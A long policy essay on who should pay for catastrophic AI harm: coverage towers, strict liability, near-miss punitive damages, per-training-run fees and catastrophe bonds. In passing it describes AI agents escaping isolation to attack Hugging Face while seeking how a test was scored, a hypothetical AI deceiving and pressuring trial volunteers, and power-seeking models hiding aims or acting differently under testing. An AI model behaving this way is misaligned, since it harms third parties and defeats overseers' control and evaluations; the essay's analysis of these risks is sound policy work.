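A newer plan would divide the loss among several payers. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) sketches a "coverage tower" for AI catastrophes. Its 37 authors include insurers, brokers, academics and employees of OpenAI and Anthropic, though only Trout necessarily endorses all of it. The paper estimates that private markets could just about cover losses in the low tens of billions of dollars. Above roughly $50bn, it expects that governments would have to provide most of the money.

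Commercial insurers would provide the first layer and help with pricing and claims. Most of the private money would come from a mutual, a non-profit insurer owned by the developers, and investors in catastrophe bonds might contribute a small amount. If the loss would still bankrupt the responsible developer, the other frontier developers would share what remained, an idea the report takes from Benjamin Friedman's 2025 proposal for "shared residual liability". The government would pay any loss still uncovered.

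The proportions in the paper's diagram are only illustrative, so the amounts in this example are invented. Suppose a developer with $10bn of its own causes a $100bn catastrophe. Commercial insurers pay the first $2bn and the mutual pays the next $18bn. The developer then pays all $10bn of its own money, four other developers pay $7.5bn each, and the government pays the last $40bn.

Whether insurance or the developer's own assets pay first affects how careful the developer is. In this arrangement insurance pays first, so the developer loses none of its own money in a $15bn accident, apart from any later rise in its premiums. If the insurers cannot see how careful it is, it has less incentive to prevent all but the largest accidents. Trout reports that Weil would make insurance pay only after the developer had used up its own assets. This would put the developer's own money at risk from the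 first dollar, but a moderate accident could ruin it.

The case for a mutual is that its members would gain from each other's safety. They could jointly fund research that no single company would pay for, lend the mutual their engineers, and put pressure on careless members. American nuclear operators already own a mutual of this kind. If developers failed to form one, Trout would have the state threaten to make commercial insurers cover them through a joint underwriting association, a pool that insurers run together to cover risks they refuse in the ordinary market. He expects such a pool to charge more than a mutual and invest less in preventing losses.

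Shared residual liability would give developers another reason to police each other, since each could owe billions for a rival's accident. But a mutual with half a dozen members cannot spread risk very far, and its members may train their models in similar ways and share the same flaws. Trout and colleagues themselves expect one company's disaster to damage the whole industry's reputation. The surviving developers would then have to raise $30bn just when investors were least willing to lend to them. The government could easily have to pay more than its planned share under the tower.

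### What exclusive liability does to deployers

If victims can sue only the developer, a hospital or bank that uses a model recklessly has less to fear from lawsuits. The effect would be greatest for the worst events, because the business would still face ordinary claims after a $50m accident but none after a $50bn one. Trout answers that users can do little about the behaviour of highly autonomous systems. That is convincing when a model escapes from its developer's own tests, but less so when a business gives an agent control of important equipment and removes the human checks.

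Trout and colleagues note a second answer, that exclusive liability usually settles only whom victims may sue, and the developer can still try to recover money from others who were at fault. Current contracts suggest that developers might try to recover it from their customers. Gregory Allen reports in *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Center for Strategic and International Studies, 2026) that OpenAI's standard business terms limit what it owes a customer to the fees of the previous twelve months, and that other developers offer similar terms, so most of the liability stays with the customer.

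Under an exclusive rule, only developers would be liable to victims, but they might write contracts that made deployers repay them. Deployers would then have a reason to be careful again, but they would also need insurance, and the lawsuits that exclusivity had removed would return as disputes between companies. A statute could limit the problem by letting developers recover only from deployers that had been grossly careless.

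### A federal backstop in stages

CSIS recommends similar layers but would add the federal one last. Its main concern is that insurers are excluding AI from ordinary business policies, which could stop companies from using the technology. A private layer would pay first, and the industry would fund a second layer through retrospective premiums, which members of an insurance scheme pay only after an accident. A government backstop would cover losses above both.

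CSIS mentions roughly $500m for the first layer and the low tens of billions for the second. These figures are close to the nuclear scheme's layers, which Trout and colleagues put at about $500m and $13bn, so they are weak evidence of the size of AI risks. CSIS does not mention a cap on developers' liability in its recommendation. But if the government paid everything above the industry's layer and never recovered the money, developers would have much the same incentives as under a cap at the top of that layer.

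CSIS wants better data before Congress commits any money. The federal National Institute of Standards and Technology would collect anonymous reports of AI incidents, much as American aviation collects pilots' reports of near misses. Companies would have to report severe incidents in health care and critical infrastructure. Federal officials and state insurance regulators would identify which AI losses businesses can no longer insure. Without this information, CSIS argues, Congress could not tell how large the layers should be, or whether it needed a backstop at all.

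A backstop may prove unnecessary. Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey, two insurance law scholars whom CSIS quotes, predicted in May 2026 that worries about the insurability of AI would turn out to be exaggerated or unwarranted. CSIS replies that a backstop would then never pay out and would cost nothing. But the promise of a backstop can still do harm by changing behaviour before anyone makes a claim. Trout and colleagues describe the federal terrorism insurance programme as a straight subsidy and cite evidence that it has created moral hazard.

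Waiting for more data is risky, and the data might never settle how large the federal layer should be. Thousands of reports about chatbots inventing refund policies would be little help in estimating the odds of a $100bn catastrophe. Trout and colleagues also cite the aftermath of the September 11, 2001 attacks, when insurers that had not priced terrorism began to exclude it, and construction projects and airlines stopped for lack of cover until the government stepped in. They estimate that a similar retreat after an AI disaster could turn about $100bn of direct damage into several trillion dollars of lost output.

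Whenever Congress acts, it will have to define the event that triggers the scheme. CSIS points out that the United States has about a hundred commercial reactors, all at known sites under one regulator, whereas a flaw in one AI model could cause losses at thousands of unrelated businesses. It wants the statute to specify the type of failure, the total loss and the official who certifies the event. Otherwise the courts would have to decide, which would be slow. The drug company Merck and its insurers took until January 2024 to settle a dispute over whether an exclusion for acts of war applied to about $1.4bn in losses from a 2017 cyberattack. Trout's "Critical AI Occurrences" need an equally clear definition, since it would determine whom victims could sue.

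### Who pays above the cap

If a developer under a $200bn cap caused $500bn of harm, the victims would bear the remaining $300bn unless the government had promised to pay it. The cap would cost them nothing if the developer would have gone bankrupt before reaching it, but a great deal if the developer could have paid the rest.

A federal backstop shifts the excess losses to taxpayers. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, asks what justifies using public money to underwrite private technological risk when the technology, unlike vaccination or renewable energy, does not clearly provide a public good. This objection is stronger against broader schemes, such as the one proposed in *Government-Backed Insurance for Artificial Intelligence Technologies*, which could cover health-care tools and self-driving cars. Trout finds little sign that the insurance market fails for small accidents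 or for harm to a product's own customers.

Trout and colleagues reply that the public already carries the catastrophic risk, because no government could credibly refuse to help after a disaster. If the government promised help in advance, it could ask for something in return, such as better security, more disclosure or payments into a fund. Trout has separately proposed that the government charge developers a fee for this protection. But Congress could impose a fee, or security and disclosure rules, without promising to pay. The promise is worth making if insurers will sell large policies only when someone else covers the extreme losses.

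aashishreddy makes a stronger claim for the backstop, arguing that without one, companies will spend too little on preventing disasters that would bankrupt them anyway. They may well spend too little, but a backstop alone would not raise the amount they have at stake. Any improvement would have to come from the compulsory insurance beneath it, or from a pool whose other members can inspect each developer.

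## The case for uncapped strict liability and extra damages for near misses

Weil would keep strict liability and compulsory insurance but remove the cap on liability. For disasters too large for anyone to pay for, he would charge developers in advance by adding damages to smaller accidents that could have been much worse. *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* sets out his plan, starting from the view that most of the expected harm from AI lies in catastrophes that nobody could compensate. Harvard College (2026) advertised a February talk by him on the same three measures, and in October he called for three changes to the law in *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short* (2026).

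### Strict liability and insurance

American courts apply strict liability to explosives and other "abnormally dangerous" activities, meaning uncommon ones that put other people at serious risk even when everyone involved is careful. Weil argues in *Your AI Breaks It?* that courts should treat the development of frontier models the same way. He told Daniel Filan in the podcast episode *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024) that this would be a modest step for judges, but that they are unlikely to take it until they understand the risks of AI better.

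He objects that courts ask narrow questions in negligence cases. After an SUV hits a pedestrian, the court asks whether the driver was speeding, drunk or texting, but not whether he needed such a heavy car or whether the trip was worth the danger to other people. Likewise, a court would ask whether a developer ran the usual safety tests, but probably not whether it should have released the model at all. Products liability has a similar weakness, because a plaintiff who alleges a bad design usually has to show that a reasonable alternative existed.

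Anthropic proposed a narrower rule in a 2024 letter about SB 1047, a California bill on frontier AI. A developer would be liable after a catastrophe if its safety plan had fallen short of best practice and the shortfall had materially contributed to the catastrophe. Weil replies that best practice may not be good enough, since the same letter described it as a subject of original research. He also points out that nobody can sue after the worst catastrophes.

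Weil would let victims sue any company whose part in the chain was abnormally dangerous, whether it trained the model, adapted it or put it to use, while Trout would send every claim to the developer. In most states, victims could collect the whole judgment from one company, which could then seek contributions from the others. This gives businesses that use AI a reason to be careful, but each would want its own insurance, which is the duplication Trout hopes to avoid.

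Developers would have to carry more insurance for models with more dangerous capabilities. A regulator would estimate the worst harm a model could do, and the developer could release it only after finding an insurer willing to cover that amount at a price the developer could afford. Weil prefers this to a government licence because release would depend on whether the model's benefits justified the premium. He also expects insurers to restrain developers who don't believe in catastrophic risk.

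That restraint is limited by the size of the policy. An insurer that has sold a $10bn policy loses $10bn whether the disaster costs $10bn or $10tn, so it has no more reason to prevent the larger one than a developer with $10bn does. Weil's third measure is meant to fill this gap.

### Charging for the disaster that did not happen

A near miss is a compensable accident caused by conduct that could also have led to a far larger disaster. In Weil's example, a drug company uses an AI system to run a clinical trial. The system can't find enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives and pressures people into joining, and some of them suffer severe side effects. They could sue and collect compensation. But the company released a system whose goals it did not understand, and a more cunning one might have hidden its aims until it could do much more damage. Weil would have the court add punitive damages,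 on top of compensation, to make the company pay for that risk.

Suppose that releasing a model carries a 1% chance of a compensable accident and a 0.01% chance of killing a million people. American regulators value a statistical life at about $10m, so the disaster would cost about $10tn, and its expected cost is $1bn. The developer would bear almost none of that expected cost, because no company could pay $10tn. To make the developer bear it through damages for compensable accidents, which have only a 1% chance of happening, courts would have to add $100bn to the damages for each one.

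In general, the extra damages equal H × q/p, where H is the harm in the disaster, q is its probability and p is the probability of the near miss. A court needs to know how many near misses of this kind to expect for each disaster (a hundred in the example), but not the exact value of either probability.

If the same release also had a one-in-a-million chance of killing all eight billion people alive, the expected harm from extinction, at $10m a life, would be $80bn. Damages for each near miss would have to rise by $8tn, and extinction, the least likely outcome, would account for nearly 99% of the award.

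Weil would also adjust the award for how closely the accident and the disaster are connected. If the precautions that prevent the accident would do nothing to prevent the disaster, extra damages only push the company to spend money in the wrong place. Suppose a measure prevents a tenth of the accidents but removes only a fiftieth of the disaster risk. That reduction in disaster risk is worth $20m to society, but a $100bn award would make the measure worth $100m to the company. An award of $20bn gives the right incentive. But the company then expects to pay only $200m per release for $1bn of expected harm, so it will probably build too much. Courts could correct this only by awarding more for other accidents that better indicate the danger.

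Ordinary damages would apply to any loss that insurance could cover. Weil thought in 2024 that the largest policies covered about $10bn. His article had set the threshold for uninsurable losses at $1tn, but he told Filan that he would start with a low threshold and raise it for developers who showed they could buy more insurance. If a developer had a $100bn policy, only the part of a possible disaster above $100bn would count toward near-miss damages.

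### Hanson's formula

The economist Robin Hanson had already proposed something similar under the name "foom liability", after a slang word for an AI that improves itself very quickly and escapes control. His damages equal (M + H) × F^N, where H is the harm to the victims, M is a fixed sum, F is a multiplier greater than one, and N is the number of warning signs, from a list of eight, that contributed to the harm. The signs include self-improvement, deception and fighting the owners for control. If F were 3 and M negligible, a $10m accident showing four of the signs would cost the company $810m.

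Hanson wanted his formula to leave judges and juries little discretion, but Weil doubts that it would, since many of the signs are matters of degree. He also sees no good reason to weight them equally. The formula also takes no account of how large the disaster could have been. One advantage is that M makes a company pay something even when a very alarming incident hurts almost nobody. Weil would welcome a statutory formula if it used quantities that juries could estimate and came close to the expected harm, but he did not think anyone could write one yet.

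### Disasters without warnings

Near-miss damages work only if near misses are much more common than disasters. Weil says that with 1,000 near misses per catastrophe, punitive damages can cover harms up to 1,000 times the largest insurable loss, while with ten they can cover only ten times that loss. If the largest insurable loss is $10bn, these limits are $10tn and $100bn. Covering extinction, valued at $80,000tn, would take about eight million near misses per extinction.

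Some of the most feared dangers would produce few near misses. A model that sought power and understood its situation might behave well until it was strong enough to succeed, so no one might be able to stop its first harmful act. Weil replies that even a capable model might act too early to keep further training from changing its goals, and that a slightly different version might fail visibly. The rule can also work without near misses, as long as developers expect them. But in *The limits of liability* (2024) he concedes that liability would not work for risks unlikely to produce warning shots, and in his essay he suggests that approval before release, as for new medicines, might then be necessary.

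The rule could also encourage developers to prevent the accidents that warn of a disaster without making the disaster less likely. Suppose the developer in the first example adds a filter that prevents nine out of ten accidents and has no effect on the disaster. If courts go on adding $100bn to each case, its expected payment falls from $1bn to $100m. A court that noticed the change would have to add $1tn to each case to restore the expected payment, and nobody could pay that. Weil admits that this worries him, and proposes awarding large sums only where preventing the accident would also have reduced the larger risk. An accident that a simple filter could have stopped would then add little. That removes the reward for superficial fixes, but if those are the only accidents that occur, the developer would pay little for the risk of disaster.

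Extra damages would also give developers a reason to conceal near misses. A developer facing a possible $100bn award could offer someone with a $1m injury $50m to settle quietly, and both would gain. Weil has suggested that part of the punitive damages might go to someone other than the plaintiff, which would give the victim even less reason to refuse. Lawmakers could let the state pursue the extra damages itself and require companies to report such accidents, but companies would still have a strong incentive to hide evidence.

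### When the developer cannot pay the award

A $5bn company cannot pay $100bn. In the first example, it would lose at most $5bn in each near miss, so its expected payment would be $50m instead of $1bn.

Near-miss damages can still change such a company's behaviour considerably, because they make it risk losing everything much more often. In the earlier example of a $500bn catastrophe, suppose near misses are always ten times as likely as the catastrophe and the same precautions prevent both. A court would then have to add about $50bn in damages for each near miss. The table assumes that the accidents do little damage and that any insurer can see how careful the company is.

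| What the developer faces | Care per year | Yearly chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| $5bn at stake, ordinary damages only | $9m | 0.2% |
| $5bn at stake, with near-miss damages | $32m | 0.06% |
| $20bn insured, ordinary damages only | $19m | 0.1% |
| $20bn insured, with near-miss damages | $65m | 0.03% |
| Able to pay $500bn | $99m | 0.02% |

A company with $5bn and no insurance takes more care under near-miss damages than a fully insured company does under a $20bn cap without them. Near-miss damages can also be combined with a cap. If a law capped total damages at $20bn for each event, including near misses, the fourth row would not change, but richer companies would take less care. Without the cap, a company with $100bn could pay the whole award, about $40bn after allowing for what it would lose in the catastrophe itself. It would spend the full $99m on care, compared with $65m under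 the cap.

These gains depend on ten near misses for every catastrophe. If there were one near miss for every ten catastrophes, near-miss damages would raise the $5bn company's spending on care only from $9m to about $9.5m. The insured rows also depend on policies paying punitive damages, which several states, including California and New York, do not allow. A legislature there that adopted Weil's plan would have to change that rule or accept that the company might have to pay the award from its own money.

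### What juries would have to estimate

Experts disagree widely about how dangerous AI is. If one witness estimates that one near miss in a hundred leads to a $10tn disaster and another estimates one in ten thousand, the award for a near miss would be $100bn on the first view and $1bn on the second. Weil expects each side to bring its own experts, as in other cases, and notes that juries already put figures on things as vague as pain and suffering. Jurors would have to decide what risk the company should have seen in this particular model when it released it, not how likely AI is to destroy humanity, and the way the model failed would be part of the evidence.

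He also argues that juries do not need to be accurate as long as their mistakes do not lean one way, since the average award a company expects is what deters it. This holds only if the company can pay any award. Suppose half of all juries award nothing and the other half award $40bn. The average award is $20bn, but a company with $20bn can lose no more than that, so it expects to pay only $10bn. Mistakes that average out therefore still weaken deterrence when some awards are more than the company can pay. Juries' estimates may also lean high, because people who know that an accident happened tend to think it was more predictable than it was.

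Weil's best reply is that every alternative needs similar knowledge. A regulator who writes safety rules must know how large the risk is and what to do about it, while a jury only has to estimate the risk. This is a good argument against relying on detailed rules alone, but it does less to show that a jury should make the estimate.

### Limits on punitive damages

Punitive damages ordinarily require malice or recklessness, which is much harder to prove than carelessness. Weil wants to remove this requirement. He relies on an argument by the economists A. Mitchell Polinsky and Shavell that punitive damages should make up for the chance that an injurer escapes liability. If only one victim in four sues, for example, each successful plaintiff should collect four times the harm. Courts have not generally adopted that rule, and Weil told Filan that he would not count on judges to adopt his proposal.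 He thinks a state legislature would have to act.

The Constitution is a more serious obstacle. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards more than nine times the compensation would satisfy due process. If the victims of a near miss lost $5m, that guideline would allow about $45m, while the first example calls for $100bn, or 20,000 times the loss. The court has considered harm that almost happened. In *TXO Production v. Alliance Resources* (1993), it upheld $10m in punitive damages on a $19,000 loss, partly because the defendant's scheme could have cost the plaintiff millions. But in *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), it said that the potential harm in such cases meant harm to the plaintiff, and it barred juries from using punitive damages to punish a company for injuring people outside the lawsuit. Nearly all the harm in Weil's calculation would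 fall on such people.

Weil replies that due process is largely about fair notice, and that with a statute companies would know in advance what they might owe. This answers part of the objection, but notice alone probably would not satisfy the rule in *Philip Morris*. A legislature could instead make the extra charge a payment to the state, which would bring the plan closer to Trout's proposal for a government fee.

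American law also limits damages for deaths. In almost every state, relatives can sue for what they lost, but nobody can sue for the value of the victim's life to the victim. Applied literally, this rule would set damages for a quick and painless extinction at zero, because no relatives would be left. Weil doubts that courts would apply it so literally, but he wants legislatures to change it anyway, since AI disasters may do most of their damage by killing people.

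### The Hugging Face breach as a test

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents closely resembles one of the near misses that Weil described to Filan two years earlier, in which a system escapes its owner's control and harms some people before someone shuts it down. About 700 agents joined the attack, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by the nonprofit evaluator METR. California sued OpenAI on November 16, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported in *California sues OpenAI* (2026).

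The compensable harm in this case is whatever the attack cost Hugging Face and anyone else it affected. The attack was also a near miss, because agents OpenAI believed it had isolated were able to reach and attack an outside company, and a similar failure might have reached a hospital or a power grid. Weil's extra damages would be part of an injured party's claim, whereas a state acting for the public would more naturally ask for penalties and court orders. California's suit could therefore establish what went wrong without putting a dollar value on the worse harm that might have followed.

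To set the extra damages, a court would have to estimate what share of such breakouts would end in disaster. If one in 1,000 led to a $1tn attack on essential services, the extra damages would be $1bn. If one in 100,000 did, they would be $10m, too little to matter much to OpenAI.

Unlike with most accidents, experts can run the same AI agents through the same test again and vary the conditions. Weil has suggested using such evaluations after an accident to see whether it could have gone much worse. Repeated runs could show how often the agents break out and what they try to do next, but they are much less informative about rare outcomes. If none of 10,000 runs ended in disaster, the true rate could still be as high as about three in 10,000, at 95% confidence. For a $1tn disaster, the award could then be anything from nothing to $300m. The agents might also behave differently if they recognised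 the rerun as a test.

The agents' aim would also matter. METR concluded that they seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored. OpenAI could argue that agents with such a narrow aim were never likely to attack a power grid. Weil anticipated this defence and would accept it only if the developer could show that it had good reason, when it chose to run the system, to be confident that the system's aims were narrow. That is hard to show, because OpenAI wrongly believed that the agents were isolated. But the attack is evidence that this particular kind of failure stops well short of catastrophe, and a court should take that into account.

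### Bills in the United States

The breach and other disclosures by AI companies prompted several proposals in Congress. Mollenkamp (2026) reported in *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* that Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, had announced a bill that would make developers liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment. At Hawley's hearing on September 30, Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, said that state tort law could already be used to hold AI companies accountable, but urged Congress to adopt strict liability.

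Representative Lori Trahan of Massachusetts has gone further in that direction with her Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act, a discussion draft announced on October 7 (Targeted News Service, *Trahan Unveils CLAIM Act Discussion Draft to Hold AI Developers Accountable*, 2026). It would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, 2026) and would make developers responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care (The Next Web, *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear, Bloomberg says*, 2026). Hawley's bill, introduced with the Democrat Chris Murphy, still depends on fault, because it would make developers liable for failing to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking skills.

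The most detailed uncapped version is the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, or ARCH Act, a model bill for state legislatures from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on extreme technological risks. It declares frontier AI development abnormally dangerous and makes developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm, defined as at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, more than $1bn of property damage or significant disruption of critical infrastructure. The deaths, injuries or property damage can come from one event or build up over twelve months. The bill covers general-purpose models capable of harm on that scale, from developers that have used more than 10²⁶ calculations in a training run.

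The bill does not cap damages. It caps only the civil penalties that a state attorney general can seek, at $5m per violation, and that cap does not apply when critical infrastructure is involved. It does not require developers to carry insurance, so a developer with $5bn would have no more at stake in a $500bn catastrophe than it would without the bill. Two provisions make it somewhat harder for a company to avoid paying. A parent company counts as a developer if it manages the development or release of the models day to day, which would stop some companies from escaping liability by putting risky work in a poor subsidiary. If several developers contributed to the same model, each is liable for the whole loss, so a rich one may have to pay a poor one's share.

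The bill would also void contracts that make customers repay developers for these damages. The institute explains in *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) that smaller businesses now carry this liability although they can do little to test or fix the models. The new rule exempts hospitals, banks and other unaffiliated users, but existing law still applies to them, so a careless user could still be held liable. This gives users more reason to be careful than exclusive liability would, but it gives up the insurance savings that exclusive liability offers.

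The ARCH Act has no provision for near misses, and its thresholds exclude most of them. The Act would not cover a failure that destroyed $900m of property, and could easily have destroyed $900bn, unless it also disrupted critical infrastructure or hurt enough people. It probably would not cover the Hugging Face attack, for the same reason. The incidents that Weil considers most useful for pricing catastrophic risk would therefore remain under ordinary law. Illinois lawmakers have considered the opposite approach in SB 3444, which would shield developers from liability if they meet certain safety requirements.

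### Europe's path

The European Union began with a proposal for capped liability. In October 2020, the European Parliament asked the Commission, which drafts EU laws, to propose strict liability for operators of high-risk AI systems, with compulsory insurance. For each event, operators would have owed at most €2m in total for death and injury, and €1m for property damage and certain economic losses. If one system's failure killed ten people, their families would have shared the €2m. The cap would have made the risk easy to insure, but it was low enough to weaken deterrence even for an ordinary industrial accident.

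The Commission's AI Liability Directive, proposed in September 2022, was milder. It kept fault as the basis of liability and tried to make fault easier to prove. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems, and in some cases could have presumed that a company's carelessness caused what the system did. The draft left strict liability and compulsory insurance to a review several years later. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

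At EU level, only the new Product Liability Directive remains. It covers products that companies put on the market after December 9, 2026, treats software, including AI systems, as a product, and does not require proof of carelessness. The 1985 directive let each country cap a producer's total liability for deaths and injuries from identical defective items, as long as the cap was at least 70 million European currency units, the predecessor of the euro. Germany, for example, set its cap at €85 million. The new directive no longer allows such caps.

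The directive is still far from Weil's plan. Victims must show that the product was defective, although a court can presume a defect when the technology makes proof excessively difficult. In most countries a producer can escape liability by showing that scientific knowledge at the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect. For AI, this defence removes liability for the unknown dangers that Weil most wants developers to look for. Only individuals can claim compensation, so a company in Hugging Face's position would have to rely on national law.

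The directive adds no damages for near misses. Such damages would fit poorly with continental legal systems, where courts generally award only compensation. The EU has moved from a very low cap backed by insurance to no cap and no duty to insure, so victims can collect only as much as the producer's own assets will cover.

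## The case for having the state set the price

Near-miss damages and ordinary liability both make a developer pay after an accident, when it may not have the money. A fee paid in advance avoids this problem. A developer with $5bn could never pay for a $500bn catastrophe, but if it runs a 0.02% yearly risk of causing one, it could pay a fee equal to the expected harm of $100m a year. Some scholars conclude that the state must deal with the largest harms before they happen, by charging for the risk or regulating it.

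### A fee for each training run

In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024), Trout proposes a compulsory federal programme for AI disasters too large to insure. A developer that trained a model above a certain size would pay a fee for that training run, and the government would pay the claims if such a disaster followed. The fee would rise with "effective compute", the number of calculations in the run multiplied by a factor for the efficiency of the algorithms. An agency such as the Department of Homeland Security would estimate the harm each kind of disaster would do. Experts, including the developers, would estimate the probabilities in a survey.

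Trout doubts that an agency could estimate the probabilities alone, because the companies know much more than it does. A survey would also let the companies report how dangerous they think a system is without revealing how it works. The government would repeat the survey, perhaps every year, and keep the scale of fees fixed between surveys. Only developers that had answered the latest survey could train a new frontier model.

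### Paying experts for honest answers

An ordinary bet pays a good forecaster only once the outcome is known, so it would not work for a disaster that may not happen for centuries, or for human extinction, after which nobody could collect. Trout would use the Bayesian Truth Serum, which Drazen Prelec published in 2004. It can pay experts as soon as they have all answered, because it compares their answers only with each other.

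Suppose the government asks 100 experts whether training a model of a certain size carries more than a 1-in-10,000 chance of a $500bn disaster. Each expert answers yes or no, and predicts what share of the others will say yes. The average prediction is 25%, but 40% say yes. The score for each answer is the natural logarithm of the ratio of its actual share to its predicted share. Experts who said yes therefore score 0.47, while those who said no score −0.22, because 60% gave that answer against a predicted 75%. The yes group scores higher, although it is the minority, because its answer was more common than predicted. A second score rewards accurate predictions.

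The method encourages honesty because people tend to take their own opinion as a sign of what others think. An expert who has concluded that the risk is high has probably seen evidence that others have seen too. She therefore expects "yes" to be more common than the group will predict, so saying yes gives her the best expected score. This works only if she believes that most of the others are answering honestly. Trout therefore wants most respondents to be independent experts, with heavy fines for collusion and modest rewards for people who report it. He would also stop participants from polling experts shortly before the official survey, so that people can't base their predictions on such a poll instead of their own knowledge.

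If most experts share a mistaken belief, their honest answers will lead the government to set the wrong fee. Trout finds that the few existing studies of the method agree with the theory, but he asks for more tests.

### Why a developer would still lie

A respondent who will have to pay the fee has a reason to understate the risk. Suppose the government sets the fee by multiplying the average answer of 100 respondents by $500bn. If all of them believe the risk is 0.02% and say so, the fee is $100m. A developer among them that answers zero instead saves $1m on every training run.

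One remedy is to make the survey prizes large enough that a developer loses more by lying than it saves on the fee. That could be expensive, since prizes of $1m for each of 100 respondents would use up the whole $100m fee. The temptation to lie also grows with the number of models a developer trains.

Alternatively, the government could ignore a developer's own answer when it sets that developer's fee. A false low answer would then save the developer nothing and would lower its rivals' fees. Trout compares this to a prisoner's dilemma, because the developers would all gain if everyone understated the risk, but each does better by giving a higher answer that raises its competitors' fees. This also rewards exaggeration. If one developer answered 2% instead of 0.02%, the average for its rivals would rise to 0.04% and their fees would double. The government could instead use the median, the answer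 in the middle, which a single extreme answer hardly moves. But the median has a serious drawback when experts honestly disagree.

### When honest experts disagree

Weil used the example of a system with a one-in-a-million chance of destroying the world. In his interview with Weil, Filan contrasted this with many people's view that the chance is above 10%. The higher figure covers AI development in general, but it would take about 100,000 of Weil's systems to add up to it.

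Suppose five experts put the chance of a $500bn disaster at 1 in 1,000, 1 in 10,000, 1 in 100,000, 1 in a million and 1 in 10 million. The average, about 0.022%, gives a fee of $111m, while the median, 1 in 100,000, gives $5m. If each expert is equally likely to be right, the fee should be based on the average, because the expected harm includes the chance that the most worried expert is right. But that expert's estimate then accounts for 90% of the fee, which falls to $14m if she leaves the panel. The median is harder to manipulate, but it ignores the tail risk that the fee is meant to price. The Bayesian Truth Serum does not help choose between the average and the median, since all five experts may be honest.

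Juries setting near-miss damages would face the same disagreement. Trout expects their estimates to be improvised and to vary widely, and suspects that companies would see good lawyers as a more reliable investment than safety measures. A jury would at least have seen how a particular system failed, but a fee works better for dangers that come without warning.

### How the fee differs from a tax

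Trout says his programme can also be seen as a Pigouvian tax, which is a tax equal to the harm an activity does to others. Weil, a former advocate of carbon taxes, told Filan that such a tax suits AI badly. Every tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage, whoever emits it, but two AI systems of the same size may pose very different dangers, depending on what their developers did to make them safe. A tax on size would discourage training but wouldn't reward developers for making their systems safer.

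Trout makes a similar objection to the fees that the government charged nuclear operators, which depended on a plant's maximum output. His own fee also depends on size, but he expects the survey to make up for this. Developers would learn from its questions which dangers to reduce, and if the industry became safer, experts would lower their estimates. But each developer would receive only part of that benefit. Suppose five equal developers each pay a fee based on the industry's average risk of the $500bn catastrophe in the earlier example. Each then takes only as much care as a company with $100bn to lose, which makes a catastrophe more than twice as likely as under full liability.

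A fee based on each developer's own risk would restore the full incentive, but the experts setting it would need to know what happens inside every company. Weil points out that a government able to judge each system that well could instead decide whether to allow it, although a tax might still help if the system's benefits were uncertain.

The fee also differs from an ordinary tax because it comes with an indemnity. A developer that pays a tax must still pay for any harm it causes, as far as it can. If the government instead covered all of a $500bn disaster in return for a fee based only on size, even a developer with $100bn would have no financial reason to spend anything on care. This problem is smaller if the indemnity begins only after the developer has lost its own money.

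Unlike private insurance, a tax also needs no lawsuits to be effective. In *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, Weil and Arnold (2025) warned California's advisers that insurance without liability probably would not make companies bear the costs they create.

### Spending the money on research

Trout would use some of the fees to correct the industry's underinvestment in safety research, through a matching scheme called quadratic financing. Developers and research institutions would propose projects, and developers would contribute to the ones they wanted. The government would then top up each project so that its total funding equaled the square of the sum of the square roots of the contributions.

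If four developers give $1m each, the square roots of their contributions (in millions) add up to 4, and the project receives the square of that sum, $16m, of which $12m is public money. If a single developer gives $4m, the project receives only $4m. Broad support counts for more than one large contribution, which makes sense for research that helps the whole industry. But a developer could turn $4m into $16m by splitting it among four shell companies, so the scheme needs checks on who is really giving.

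Developers would presumably fund whatever research they expected to lower their next fee, so the money would reduce real dangers only if the survey covered them.

### Taxes and bonds proposed since 2025

Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, count catastrophic risk among the costs that AI developers impose on others. They argue that a tax on unusually high profits could raise money from the companies that gain most from very large models, but it would not price the risk, because a safer developer with the same profits would owe the same tax. A tax on models above a certain size encourages companies to restructure around the threshold. Faivre and Cen also consider lower rates for systems that do well on public safety benchmarks, but warn that companies could pass the tests without reducing the danger much.

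Several AI-related taxes, proposed or approved, have other aims and would not charge a developer more for a more dangerous model. Senator Bernie Sanders's bill would levy a one-off tax, paid in shares, on large AI companies to start a public wealth fund, and Virginia lawmakers have approved a tax on the electricity that data centres use. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, propose "token taxes", surcharges on the use of AI models, to deal with economic harms such as shrinking tax revenue.

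Benjamin Friedman's plan to make rival developers pay what a bankrupt one cannot would come closer to charging for risk, because each rival's share would depend on how risky it is. In Lawfare, he suggests estimating that risk from computing power, model size and AI revenue, much as the federal deposit insurer uses formulas to charge banks. But these three inputs are also mostly measures of size.

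Other proposals would let investors set the price. *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (Reti and Weil, 2026) proposes that developers issue bonds whose investors would lose their money if a defined catastrophe happened. The developer would pay the investors interest, and an independent index of its safety would set part of the rate. Regulators could make the bonds a condition of a licence. *AI Risk Bonds* (Papyshev, Chan and Migliorini, 2026) suggests similar bonds for harm from present-day systems.

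Reti and Weil estimate that five leading developers, each paying about $10m a year, could support $350m to $500m of cover at first. That is at most a thousandth of a $500bn loss, although they think the market could reach $3bn to $5bn within years. Trout and colleagues doubt that bond prices alone would be very informative, because investors know far less than developers and someone would still have to assess the risk. Investors also have no reason to charge for the risk of extinction, since holding the bond would leave them no worse off if it happened.

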